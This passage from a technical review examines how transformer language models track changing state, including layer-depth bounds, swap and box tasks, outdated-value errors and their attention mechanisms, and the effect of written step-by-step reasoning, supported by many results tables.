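$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, turn the same idea into a lower bound on the number of layers. They draw a graph with a node for each state of each box and an arrow from every state to those computed directly from it. The depth of the graph 𝒢 is the number of arrows on its longest path. Their theorem gives the minimum number of attention layers:

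$$L_{\min}(\mathcal{G}) = \lceil \log_2(\text{depth}(\mathcal{G}) + 1) \rceil$$

The two-swap example has depth 2 and needs two layers. Four layers are enough for a depth of 15, and five for 31. The proof uses the fact that each added layer can roughly double the number of earlier steps a state has information about. For example, if each state has information about the previous three steps, one more layer lets it read from the state four steps back, which has information about the three steps before that, so it now has information about the previous seven.

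The paper's abstract gives the bound as log₂(*n* + 1) for *n* state changes, but the theorem uses depth, the number of arrows on the longest path, which can be much smaller than *n*. One of the paper's sample texts has 13 operations and a depth of five, so the bound is three layers instead of four.

The theorem also assumes that a layer can connect only states directly linked in the graph. Fagnou and colleagues compare this to a linked list, where each entry contains only the location of the next entry. The assumption is too strict when operations name their objects. The graph has an arrow for every put, remove and move, but a model can go straight to the last mention of the apple.

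Even without names, a layer may do more than the assumption allows. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of reorderings of five objects and gave them the correct result after every step. Without writing out intermediate results, two-layer models could track about 8 steps and four-layer models about 30. The bound would allow only 3 and 15, so these layers must combine more than neighbouring pairs. The increase from 8 to 30 is still close to a doubling per layer. Eight-layer models reached about 110 steps, but the longest test had 128, so their limit might have been higher on longer sequences.

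### A harder boxes dataset

Fagnou and colleagues tested their bound by training small models from scratch. In an abstract task, each number in a sequence points to a position in the previous block, and the model has to follow the pointers back up to 15 steps. The theorem predicts that this requires at least four layers. Accuracy was 50% with one layer, 78% with two, 91% with three, 98.5% with four and 100% with five. The test also includes many short chains, so the high score for three layers is consistent with the theorem.

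They also modified attention so that a single layer can follow a whole chain. If the attention weights *A* link each sentence to the one it depends on, then *A*² links it to the one two steps back, and so on. The modified layer adds up all these paths:

$$Y = (1-\gamma)\left(A + \gamma A^2 + \gamma^2 A^3 + \dots\right)V = (1-\gamma)\,A\,(I-\gamma A)^{-1}V$$

Here *V* contains the value vectors, and γ, which was 0.9 in the experiments, gives longer paths less weight.

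The boxes task has two datasets. The default one has 32 operations per text, most of which name their objects. In the harder one, every move takes "the contents" of a box, and half of the boxes start empty, so each object moves more often. The table shows how often a model got the contents of every box right.

| Model | Default dataset | Harder dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 layers | 45.1% | 58.8% |
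| Standard, 3 layers | 65.3% | 84.8% |
| Standard, 4 layers | 83.7% | 94.3% |
| Standard, 5 layers | 84.6% | 97.0% |
| Modified attention, 2 layers | 70.6% | 99.1% |

The standard models unexpectedly do better on the harder dataset. Its texts have between 1 and 31 operations, but the program that generates them produces short ones more often, so about half should have fewer than six. Comparing the two columns therefore can't show whether naming the objects makes the task easier.

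In the last row, a two-layer model with the modified layer beats the five-layer standard model on the harder dataset, but on the default dataset it doesn't beat even the four-layer standard model. Following chains therefore seems to be the main difficulty only when the moves don't name their objects. Fagnou and colleagues similarly consider the default dataset too easy because most of its sentences name the items.

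They also take the 97% with five layers as support for the bound, since log₂ 32 is 5. But four layers already reached 94%, and few of the texts can contain a chain of close to 31 steps. A standard model also needs some of its layers to interpret the sentences before it can combine them.

### What models learn when trained on reorderings

A model with enough layers could still learn a different method. Li and colleagues looked inside models that had learned to combine long sequences of reorderings. They mainly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, on sequences of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. Each reordering was a single token, and the model had to give the resulting arrangement after each one. The fine-tuned models had learned one of two methods that are faster than working through the sequence one step per layer, and they showed no sign of using that slower method.

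The first is the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring operations as described above. At layer *l*, the token at position *t* should hold the combined effect of the last 2^*l* reorderings:

$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$$

Probes and attention patterns both support this. The longest sequence for which probes could recover the correct arrangement grew roughly exponentially with layer depth, whereas a step-by-step method would add one position per layer. The attention patterns formed a rough tree, in which higher layers connected tokens that were further apart, but they had enough extra links that several trees may overlap.

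The third kind of evidence comes from patching. The researchers changed the first reordering, then restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to some position. In the lowest layers, restoring a short stretch brought back the original answer. The stretch needed grew exponentially in higher layers, because the effect of the first reordering had already spread to later tokens.

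The second method, the parity-associative algorithm, first finds the parity of the overall reordering. Any reordering is equivalent to a series of swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. To find the parity of the result, the model only needs to count the odd reorderings, in any order. This rules out half of the possible arrangements. The model then finds the right one among the rest by combining operations in much the same way as in the first method.

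| Test | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for parity | fail in every layer, or succeed only in the last | succeed from an early layer |
| Attention heads that favour odd reorderings | none | several in the early layers |
| Sequences longer than in training | parity and arrangement go wrong at the same length | parity stays correct for longer |
| Order of learning | parity and arrangement together | parity first |

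With three objects, the strongest such head in a parity-associative model attended significantly more to odd reorderings at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest in an associative model. Around the second layer of a parity-associative model, probes gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if the model had computed the parity but not yet determined which of the three arrangements with that parity was correct.

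Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of the two algorithms, so the models' actual computations may be messier. Which algorithm a model learned depended heavily on its training. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, but learned the other one if they were first trained to predict parity. Models that learned the associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences.

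### Several swaps in ordinary models

These results don't show that an ordinary pretrained model combines operations when it reads about boxes. Li and colleagues' models were trained on 900,000 sequences and corrected after every step, which rewards a model for combining operations as it reads. Their input was also much simpler, because a single token specified the whole reordering. A model reading "Swap the contents of Box S and Box T" must first work out the reordering from several words and connect the labels to earlier sentences. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

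Xin (2026) tested this more directly in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*. Models with up to 14 billion parameters were given an arrangement of four letters in four boxes, followed by 2 to 24 swaps. The model had to give the final contents of all four boxes, so a random guess would be right one time in 24, or about 4%. Each length had 300 problems, and the prompt included three worked examples.

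When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy on problems with two swaps rose with size in the post-trained Qwen3 models, from 9% in the smallest to 58% in the largest. On problems with four or more swaps, the capable models averaged 4.1%, no better than guessing.

The largest model's 58% score shows that it sometimes combines two swaps, but not that it gets their order right. If the pairs of boxes are random, at most about a third of two-swap problems are easy, because the swaps involve separate boxes or the second undoes the first. In the rest, the swaps share one box and together rotate the contents of three boxes, as in the rabbit example. Reversing the order of the swaps reverses the rotation. A model that identified the three boxes but guessed the direction would get half of these problems right and score 60% to 67% overall, slightly more than the best model did. Separate results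 for swaps that share a box would show whether the models do better than guessing the direction.

The longer problems all have an even number of swaps, so only 12 of the 24 arrangements are possible at the end. A model that used parity and then guessed among those 12 would be right about 8% of the time. These models averaged 4.1%, which gives no sign that they use the parity shortcut that some of the fine-tuned models had learned.

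A lack of layers can't explain the failure at four swaps, because combining four swaps in pairs takes only two rounds and these models have dozens of layers. Something similar happened when He and colleagues described rotations of an object in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. The models did just as badly on a version in which the order of the operations makes no difference and a single pass could in principle add everything up. So long chains aren't their only difficulty. They may never have learned to turn such descriptions into rules that they can combine, or the tables of rotations in the prompt may have been too hard to use without written reasoning.

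Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty in Xin's task. When Qwen3-14B wrote down the contents of all four boxes after each swap, it was right on 99.7% of problems with 24 swaps. It also relied on what it had written. When Xin replaced a written arrangement with a wrong one, the model continued from the wrong one in 99.6% of cases. Each written arrangement works like a new set of descriptions, so the model only has to apply one swap at a time.

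## Why models sometimes return an outdated value

A model can return an outdated value even when the text states the new one directly. Suppose a text sets `x` to 14 and later to 22. The model needs only the second assignment to answer correctly, but the first remains in the KV cache, still linking `x` to 14, and the model may answer 14 instead of 22.

### Overwriting one variable many times

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave one variable a series of values and asked models for the latest one. They padded each text with unrelated lines to a total of 20, 40 or 80 lines, so they could vary the number of old values, *k*, without changing the length. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 texts for each *k*.

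| Old values (*k*) | Correct answers | Errors | Errors that returned an old value | Share of these that were the most recent old value | Share if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 54 | 54 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 113 | 113 | 81% | 25% |
| 8 | 45% | 166 | 164 | 44% | 12.5% |

Of the 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were other values that appeared in the text. The model was almost always right on equally long texts that never reassigned the variable. When the variable had two old values, accuracy fell from 91% in 20-line texts to 70% in 80-line texts.

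Larger models tolerate more reassignments. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o made 7 errors in 50 texts and Qwen2.5-72B made 11. In every error, the model returned an old value. In a separate test with 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one in 32 of 36 texts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in that test, but newer models still fail on long logs in which operations depend on one another.

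Studies disagree about whether models that return an outdated value tend to return an early one or a recent one. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models long streams of updates to 46 variables. When the models failed to give the latest value, 56% of the errors were earlier values of the same variable, and most of the rest contained no value. With few updates, the wrong values came from close to the start of the stream. Wang and Sun (2025) used a very similar task in *Unable to Forget*, but there, with few updates, the wrong values came from just before the latest one. They spread to older values as updates accumulated.

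### The current value remains readable

A model can return an outdated value even when the current one can still be read from its internal state. Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about music, meals and ways of learning. They used a probe on the final layer, just before the answer, to predict the current value from 21 possibilities. When Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82.2%. These probabilities were only about 7 percentage points lower than when the models answered correctly. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached at most 6.4%.

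The model therefore still contains the information, though perhaps in a form that its output layer doesn't use. Some of these answers may not be real errors. Half of the dialogues contain a later remark in which the user is "still thinking about" an old value, and 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers came from that half. A person might also take such a remark as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to say that the old value no longer applied, the share of Qwen's answers in these dialogues that gave the old value fell from 85% to 26%.

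Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the effect. In another test, every dialogue stated clearly that the old value was out of date, and only the position of that statement varied. Qwen returned the old value 15% of the time when the statement was far from the question and 37% when it was near, while GPT-4o never returned it.

### Where the model reads from

If the current value is available, the model may be reading from the wrong place. For each attention head at the last token, Guo and colleagues measured the share of attention on old values:

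$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

The old assignments' share of Qwen's total attention to old and current assignments (*A*) was 19.4 percentage points higher when it returned an old value than when it was right, after a correction for text length. In Llama the difference was only 1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. A shift of attention towards the old value also isn't enough to cause an error, because in five models a conflicting update caused such a shift even when the answer was correct.

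Replacement experiments provide causal evidence. For 120 texts that Qwen got wrong, the researchers made versions it got right by renaming the variable in the earlier lines, so that only the last line was about the queried variable. The values stayed in place. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the current value's lead over the old value this restored.

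| Copied from the successful run | Share of the score difference restored |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Keys of the current assignment | −21.3% |

The result for the late layers is unsurprising, because they are close to the answer. The result for the old keys is more informative. Copying these keys from the successful run, where they belong to other variables, makes the old values a poorer match for the question. This change alone restores about half of the difference.

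Copying the current keys moved the model further towards the old value, possibly because the original keys also reflect the earlier lines and so mark this line as a reassignment. The successful run has no earlier assignments of the variable, so its keys would lack that mark. If this is right, the model stores some useful information about the update while reading it, but not enough to return the new value reliably.

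Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so Guo and colleagues could examine all of them. Removing the heads that most favoured old values corrected 38% of errors. Random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 9% on average, though some sets corrected almost 30%. One head in layer 8 gave the current value 57% of its attention when the model was right and 8% when it returned an old value. The information the head would copy from the current value hardly differed between the two cases. Replacing a few inputs to this head's keys restored 75% of the score difference, while replacing random inputs restored 6%.

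Later text can cancel the effect of a repair. Copying the correct key into the update fixed 93% of Pythia's errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. The repaired key stays in place, but later tokens add their own keys.

### How many old values outweigh one current value

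A one-layer model shows how this competition can work without any loss of information. Assume that it attends only to the *k* + 1 assignments of one variable, and returns each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Each old value has the score μ and the current one has μ + Δ. With softmax temperature *T*, the probability of the current value is

$$P = \frac{e^{(\mu+\Delta)/T}}{e^{(\mu+\Delta)/T} + k\,e^{\mu/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

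If all scores are equal, Δ is 0 and the current value gets 1/(*k* + 1) of the attention. With 64 old values, that is 1/65, or about 1.5%. To reach one half, the term $k\,e^{-\Delta/T}$ must equal 1, so

$$\Delta = T \ln k$$

At *T* = 1, the current value needs an advantage of 0.69 over two old values, 2.08 over eight and 4.16 over 64. Each doubling of *k* adds 0.69. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same logarithmic rule for one relevant token among many irrelevant ones. A model could raise the advantage as old values accumulate, but only up to a limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when scores have fixed upper and lower limits, the attention on any single item eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of items.

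The formula fits Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fairly well. Solving it for Δ gives about 2.2 with two old values and 1.9 with four or eight, so a nearly constant advantage would produce most of the decline. But the fit hides some problems:

- The most recent old value came back far more often than the others, so their scores can't be equal.
- Qwen always gave its most likely answer. An old value therefore had to beat the current one by itself, and a large combined weight for several different old values wouldn't be enough. Having more of them still matters, because each is another chance for one to come out ahead.
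- Extra unrelated lines would not change the odds between current and old values if their scores stayed fixed, yet Qwen did worse in longer texts.

Chattaraj and Raj's results also show that accuracy depends on more than the number of competing values. They asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each variable in the same texts. Both questions have the same number of wrong values, but every model did better overall on the first value. With 300 values per variable, average accuracy was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest.

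Order therefore matters, but rotary position embedding doesn't guarantee that attention favours the latest value. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single rotation that repeats every 10 tokens. If the current value is one token back and the old value is five back, the odds favour the current one by about 6 to 1. Moving both five tokens further back reverses the odds, even though their order is the same. Real attention heads combine many rotations and can learn other signs of order, so the example doesn't show that models must fail.

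### Redirecting attention

Guo and colleagues next tried to correct the answers by changing attention in selected heads. At the last token of the prompt, they added an amount β to the attention scores of tokens with the current value and subtracted β from the scores of tokens with old values. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$. The fixed version uses the same β for every text, while the adaptive version uses the smallest β that reaches a target ratio for each text, up to a maximum.

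The table shows accuracy on 960 preference dialogues that the researchers had not used to choose the heads. For comparison, they tested a reminder that stated the current value just before the question.

| Model | Version | Original | Attention redirected | With a reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | adaptive | 16% | 95% | 99% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | adaptive | 28% | 93% | 69% | 514 of 541 |
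| Llama-3.1-8B | adaptive | 42% | 89% | 65% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | adaptive | 5% | 81% | 98% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | adaptive | 47% | 92% | 83% | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed | 38% | 69% | 88% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | fixed | 41% | 42% | 99% | 13 of 491 |

At least 98% of already correct answers stayed correct. Redirecting attention in random heads or towards random tokens brought no comparable gain, and reversing the change lowered accuracy. The near-total failure in Qwen2.5-14B may come from the choice of heads, which the researchers selected using a different method than for the adaptive version.

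This is a test of control, not a practical fix, because a program that knows the dialogue's format has to find the current value first and could then just give the answer. The repair also doesn't prove that misplaced attention caused the original errors. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference in attention between right and wrong answers, yet redirecting its attention corrected 85% of its old-value errors. Prompting is much less effective than redirecting attention. When Wang and Sun told models to forget or ignore earlier values, accuracy barely improved.

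### Old and new requests in a dialogue

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) found similar competition in dialogues where users look for restaurants, hotels and other services. They tested eight models on 304 cases in which a user changed a request, for example from Italian to Thai food. Given the two values, probes identified the old one at its mention 87% to 90% of the time and the new one at its mention 89% to 94% of the time. Both results are expected, since both mentions stay in the KV cache.

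Just before the model wrote its database search, probes identified the current value only 48% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Some models still chose the right value. Dokme and Heck tested models on pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue. Llama-3.1-70B was right about both dialogues in 72% of pairs, compared with 3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Guo and colleagues probed models after the question had specified the variable, whereas the database-search probes were applied before the model had written the name of the field it would fill in. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 84.8% that Guo and colleagues report. When Dokme and Heck supplied the field's name, such as "food", probes could identify its value in 62% to 94% of cases, up from 18% to 31% one step earlier. This fits query-time computation, although the test covered values in general,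 not the choice between an old and a new one.

Mentions of outdated values also directly cause some of the errors. When the models searched for an outdated value, hiding its mention corrected 17 of 28 searches (61%) by Qwen2.5-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) by Llama-3.1-8B. Hiding other text corrected 7% to 11% of searches.

### From variables to boxes

The closest match in the boxes task is a question about where an object is after several moves that name it. If models gather the moves in parallel, as Tang and colleagues found, the last move has to override the earlier ones, just as a variable's latest value has to override its old ones.

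For questions about a box's contents, however, the description is still true after a put operation, so a model that shifted all its attention to the latest sentence would leave out the object described. A removal gives the model no new value to attend to, and the model seems to rely on a remove tag instead.

A swap instruction doesn't state which object ends up in which box, so anyone who wanted to redirect attention to the right object would first have to work that out. If a model names the object that the queried box held at the start, the old binding between box and object may have outweighed the new one, or the model may never have applied the swap. Probing the model for the right object just before it gives such a wrong answer would help distinguish these two explanations.

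Outdated values also account for fewer errors on boxes. Guo and colleagues tested 600 questions from Kim and Schuster's dataset, and 47% of the answers were fully correct. Only 26% of the errors exactly matched an earlier state of the queried box. This count misses answers that mix old and current objects. It can also include errors with another cause. For example, if a model names the key in Box 1 but omits the ring that was added, its answer matches an earlier state of the box.

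## How accuracy falls as operations accumulate

Models answer fewer questions correctly as more operations affect the box the question asks about. If a model applied the operations one at a time, with the same chance of a mistake at each step, accuracy would fall by the same factor with every operation. The actual results are less regular, partly because adding operations can also change other things, such as the length of the text and how many objects, if any, end up in the box.

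### The first measurements

In early 2023, Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 still named the exact contents of a box more than 25% of the time after seven operations on that box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents, so they were nearly always wrong once the contents had changed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but its accuracy also fell with more operations. When some operations moved "the contents" of a box without naming them, GPT-3.5's accuracy quickly fell almost to chance.

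The guessing baseline picks up to three objects at random from those that share a clause with the queried box, which works much better than picking from all objects in the text.

Kim and colleagues published exact figures for open models in 2024. The models saw two worked examples, then listed the contents of all seven boxes. The table gives the percentage of boxes whose contents they got exactly right.

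| Operations on the box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,303 | 1,410 | 1,083 | 651 | 288 | 142 | 106 | 29 |
| Guessing | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Code Llama 13B | 96 | 61 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 22 | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99 | 72 | 44 | 31 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99 | 77 | 54 | 47 | 41 | 37 | 43 | 38 |

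Most of the decline happens within the first three or four operations. The last column is unreliable because it contains only 29 questions. Code Llama 70B got 11 of them right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 23% to 56%.

An overall average would hide most of this decline. The original Llama 7B scored 29% overall, but 98% on boxes that no operation had affected and 4% on the rest.

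After one operation, Code Llama 13B, which had extra training on code, was more than twice as accurate as Llama 2 13B. In the 70B model, the extra training made little difference after one operation but nearly doubled accuracy after four. These results don't prove that code is responsible, because the Llama 2 models did not get an equal amount of extra training on ordinary text. Extra training on mathematics brought little improvement, but most of the mathematics datasets were much smaller.

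Accuracy need not fall steeply on this task. In Kim and Schuster's tests, T5 was almost perfect after training on texts with up to twelve operations, however many operations involved the box. When they trained it on texts with at most two operations, it still got more than 45% right on longer sequences. A model that, unlike T5, reads only from left to right might not learn the task as easily.

### A constant chance of error

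Tang and colleagues measured a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, for their 2026 paper. With two worked examples, its accuracy fell from 91.3% after one operation to 57.3% after seven. If the model had the same chance *p* of handling each operation correctly, and any mistake spoiled the answer, accuracy after *n* operations would be

$$A(n) = p^n, \qquad\text{and with } p = 0.913,\quad A(7) = 0.913^7 \approx 0.53$$

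That is close to the measured 57.3%, but the agreement is much worse in between.

| Operations on the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Constant success rate (%) | 91.3 | 83.4 | 76.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 52.9 |

The model's accuracy falls by almost 18 percentage points with the second operation, about twice the drop the formula predicts. It falls by only 6 more points over the next four operations, although the formula predicts a drop of 25. Accuracy rises from four operations to five, which could not happen if the success rate were constant.

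The older models depart from the formula even more. Code Llama 70B was 77% accurate after one operation. With a constant success rate per operation, its accuracy would have fallen to 15% after seven, but it measured 38%.

A curve can flatten like this simply because some texts are harder than others. Suppose a model handles each operation correctly 99% of the time in half of the texts and 55% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy is 77% after one operation. After seven, it is

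$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.99^7 + 0.55^7\right) \approx 0.47$$

whereas 0.77⁷ is only 0.16. The model soon fails on nearly all the hard texts, and the easy ones keep the average up.

Operations can also cancel each other. If a text puts a ring into Box 1 and later removes it, a model that ignores both sentences still gives the right answer. In these tests a box never holds more than three objects, so the answer doesn't keep getting longer as operations accumulate.

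The formula also assumes that a model works through the operations in order. If the model instead gathers the relevant sentences in parallel, as Tang and colleagues conclude, errors would not multiply from one step to the next. However, variation between texts could produce the flat middle of the curve even in a model that works step by step, so the flat middle is not evidence for parallel processing.

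### Why accuracy goes up and down

Without worked examples, accuracy doesn't fall smoothly at all. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B on the same texts with three kinds of prompt.

| Operations on the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worked examples | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Unfinished sentence only | 28.8 | 56.3 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 49.7 | 26.4 |
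| Instruction, no examples | 75.2 | 42.0 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 33.3 |

The model does better after an even number of operations when the prompt is only an unfinished sentence, but after an odd number, at least up to five, when the prompt includes an instruction. A change in prompt format is unlikely to reverse the model's ability to track objects in this way, so the cause is more likely to be the answers that each format makes easy.

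Tang and colleagues trace many of the errors to empty boxes, which don't fit the unfinished sentence. They don't explain the alternation, but the way they generated the texts suggests a reason. About three quarters of the boxes should start with exactly one object. If each operation adds or removes one object, such a box can be empty only after an odd number of operations, so empty boxes would be more common then.

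Results for CodeLlama-13B allow a rough check, because Tang and colleagues report its accuracy both with and without empty boxes. If the model never gets an empty box right, the ratio of the two figures gives the share of boxes that are not empty. After one operation, accuracy was 5.1% on all boxes and 12.6% without the empty ones, so the share of empty boxes would be

$$1 - \frac{5.1}{12.6} \approx 0.60$$

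The same calculation gives 19% after two operations, 48% after three, 28% after four, 39% after five, 26% after six and 42% after seven. The values alternate as expected, and are higher after an odd number of operations.

If Llama-3.1-70B also fails on every empty box when it sees only the unfinished sentence, its accuracy on the other boxes would be about 71% after one operation and 69% after two, so the first jump would disappear. After that, the estimates are 51%, 60%, 49%, 67% and 45%. The alternation is weaker but still there, so empty boxes can't fully explain it.

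The number of objects in the answer may explain some of the rest. A model has to name every object in the box, so if it finds each one 90% of the time, it gets a box with one object right 90% of the time but a box with two only 81%. Among non-empty boxes, those with an odd number of operations would mostly hold two objects, while many of those with an even number would hold one. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 curves separate the results by the number of objects in the answer.

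### Long texts and many relevant operations

The number of operations on the queried box differs from the number in the whole text. In the boxes task, a put or remove affects one box and a move affects two. If the three are equally common, twelve operations make about 16 changes across seven boxes, an average of 2.3 per box. A box with seven changes therefore nearly always comes from a long text, and some of the errors on such boxes may be due to the text's length.

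Both 70B models in the 2024 test got 99% of the questions about unchanged boxes right, even though many of those questions followed several operations on other boxes. So operations on other boxes don't stop a strong model from copying an unchanged box's description, but they might interfere when the model has to combine several sentences. Comparing boxes that have changed one, three and seven times by the end of equally long texts would show how much.

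Differences between tests can matter more than extra operations. Code Llama 13B scored 61% after one operation in Kim and colleagues' test but 20% in Tang and colleagues', even though it saw two worked examples and listed all seven boxes in both. After two operations, it scored 33% and 38%, respectively. Tang and colleagues' 2026 texts name the object before the box and start with fewer objects per box, so one operation can more easily empty a box. They also used a compressed version of the model.

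Kim and colleagues forced every answer into the required format, which alone raised Llama 2 70B's overall score from 55% to 62%. Scores from different studies therefore don't form a single curve, and a newer model's higher score may partly reflect an easier format.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes down intermediate results can read them back, so it doesn't have to combine all the operations before it writes its first word. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) compares models from 2023 and 2024 with and without a request for written reasoning.

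One of their tasks resembles the swaps discussed earlier. One person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and pairs of them exchange what they hold up to ten times. In another task, pressing a switch turns the lights in certain rooms on or off. The result of each swap depends on the swaps before it, whereas whether a room's light is on depends only on the last switch pressed that controls it.

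The table gives Llama 3 70B's accuracy in percent, based on 50 texts. The second row is a calculated comparison.

| Swaps or switch presses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps, reasoning not requested | 100 | 100 | 58 | 38 | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| A rule that uses only one swap | 100 | 100 | 56 | 41 | 36 | 34 | 33 |
| Swaps, reasoning requested | 100 | 100 | 72 | 86 | 90 | 82 | 62 |
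| Lights, reasoning not requested | 100 | 96 | 90 | 92 | 86 | 88 | 68 |
| Lights, reasoning requested | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

The rule in the second row is the shortcut for single swaps described earlier. It applies only the last swap that involves the person in the question and reads it against the original objects. When the pairs are random, there is a chance of 1/3ⁿ⁻¹ that every swap after the first leaves this person out, and the rule is then certain to be right. Otherwise it is right a third of the time. This gives an accuracy of

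$$\frac{1}{3^{n-1}} + \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{1}{3^{n-1}}\right) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3^n}$$

Up to five swaps, the model's results are very close to those the rule would produce. This doesn't prove that the model follows the rule, because a model that guesses whenever it needs more than one swap would get the same score. But the results show no sign that it combines swaps without written reasoning. This agrees with Xin's later results, in which models without written reasoning did no better than guessing from four swaps onwards.

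When the model writes out its reasoning, it clearly does combine swaps. Apart from the unexplained dip at two swaps, its results correspond to a success rate of 94% to 98% per swap. A constant chance of error is a more natural assumption here than for the boxes task, because each written step depends on the one before.

GPT-4o answered at least 90% of the swap questions correctly at every length, whether or not the prompt requested reasoning. It probably wrote out its steps in both cases, so this isn't evidence that it can track ten swaps internally. Rezaee and colleagues found that the correlation between the length of its answers and the number of updates was 0.85 without the request and 0.91 with it. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.79.

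Models also did better when people on a line moved by a stated distance than when they swapped places. When the distances are given, a model can add up one person's movements in any order and ignore everyone else. Rezaee and colleagues found written answers in which models did this. Adding more people to the line did not make the swaps harder, probably because more of the questions were then about two people whose relative order had not changed.

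### A log of 2,048 handoffs

For their 2026 paper, Guo and colleagues gave newer models a much longer chain of operations. Sixteen slots each hold a parcel or a software file with its own number. Each handoff moves the contents of two, three or four slots around a cycle, without naming the contents. The log contains 2,048 handoffs, but only those marked "committed" and on the "production" branch take effect. The model must say what is in one slot at the end.

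The models could reason in writing but had no tools. Each log had a control version that stated the final contents of every slot.

| Model | Correct from the full log | Stopped at the output limit | Correct from the final contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 9 | 40 of 40 |

The control shows that the models understood the question, but it is also much shorter than the log. Opus was right in 18 of the 31 cases it finished (58%). These scores come from two 2026 models and don't indicate what later models can do.

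Long histories are not always this difficult. In another test by Guo and colleagues, four reasoning models planned bookings and meetings after 24 or 96 changes to the requirements. They found the best plan in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the remaining answers were incomplete or unusable rather than wrong. New requirements in this test mostly replace old ones, so a model doesn't have to trace a chain of changes.

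### Tracing one slot or simulating all of them

A model can solve the log in writing in two obvious ways. It can start from the initial contents and update all 16 slots at each handoff, which amounts to keeping a written running record. Or it can start from the queried slot at the end and trace its contents backwards, which is a written form of query-time computation.

All 31 answers that Opus completed described a backward trace. Six of the nine that reached the 128,000-token limit had instead begun to simulate every slot forwards. Claude Sonnet 5 also simulated forwards in four trial logs and reached the limit each time.

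The backward trace is much shorter because the model can skip handoffs that don't involve the current slot and never has to write down the other 15. A full simulation needs roughly 16 times as many slot updates if all slots change about equally often. That would be worth the effort if there were questions about several slots, but here there is only one question.

One of Opus's errors shows how the trace works. The question was about slot S01, and the log ended with these handoffs:

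| Line | Slots in the cycle | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | S11, S14, S04, S15 | yes |
| 2046 | S04, S06, S12, S10 | no |
| 2047 | S01, S03, S06, S13 | yes |
| 2048 | S14, S09 | yes |

Each slot's contents move to the next slot in the list, and the last slot's contents move to the first. Line 2048 doesn't involve S01. In line 2047, the contents of S13 move to S01, so the trace continues from S13. Line 2046 has no effect, and line 2045 doesn't involve S13.

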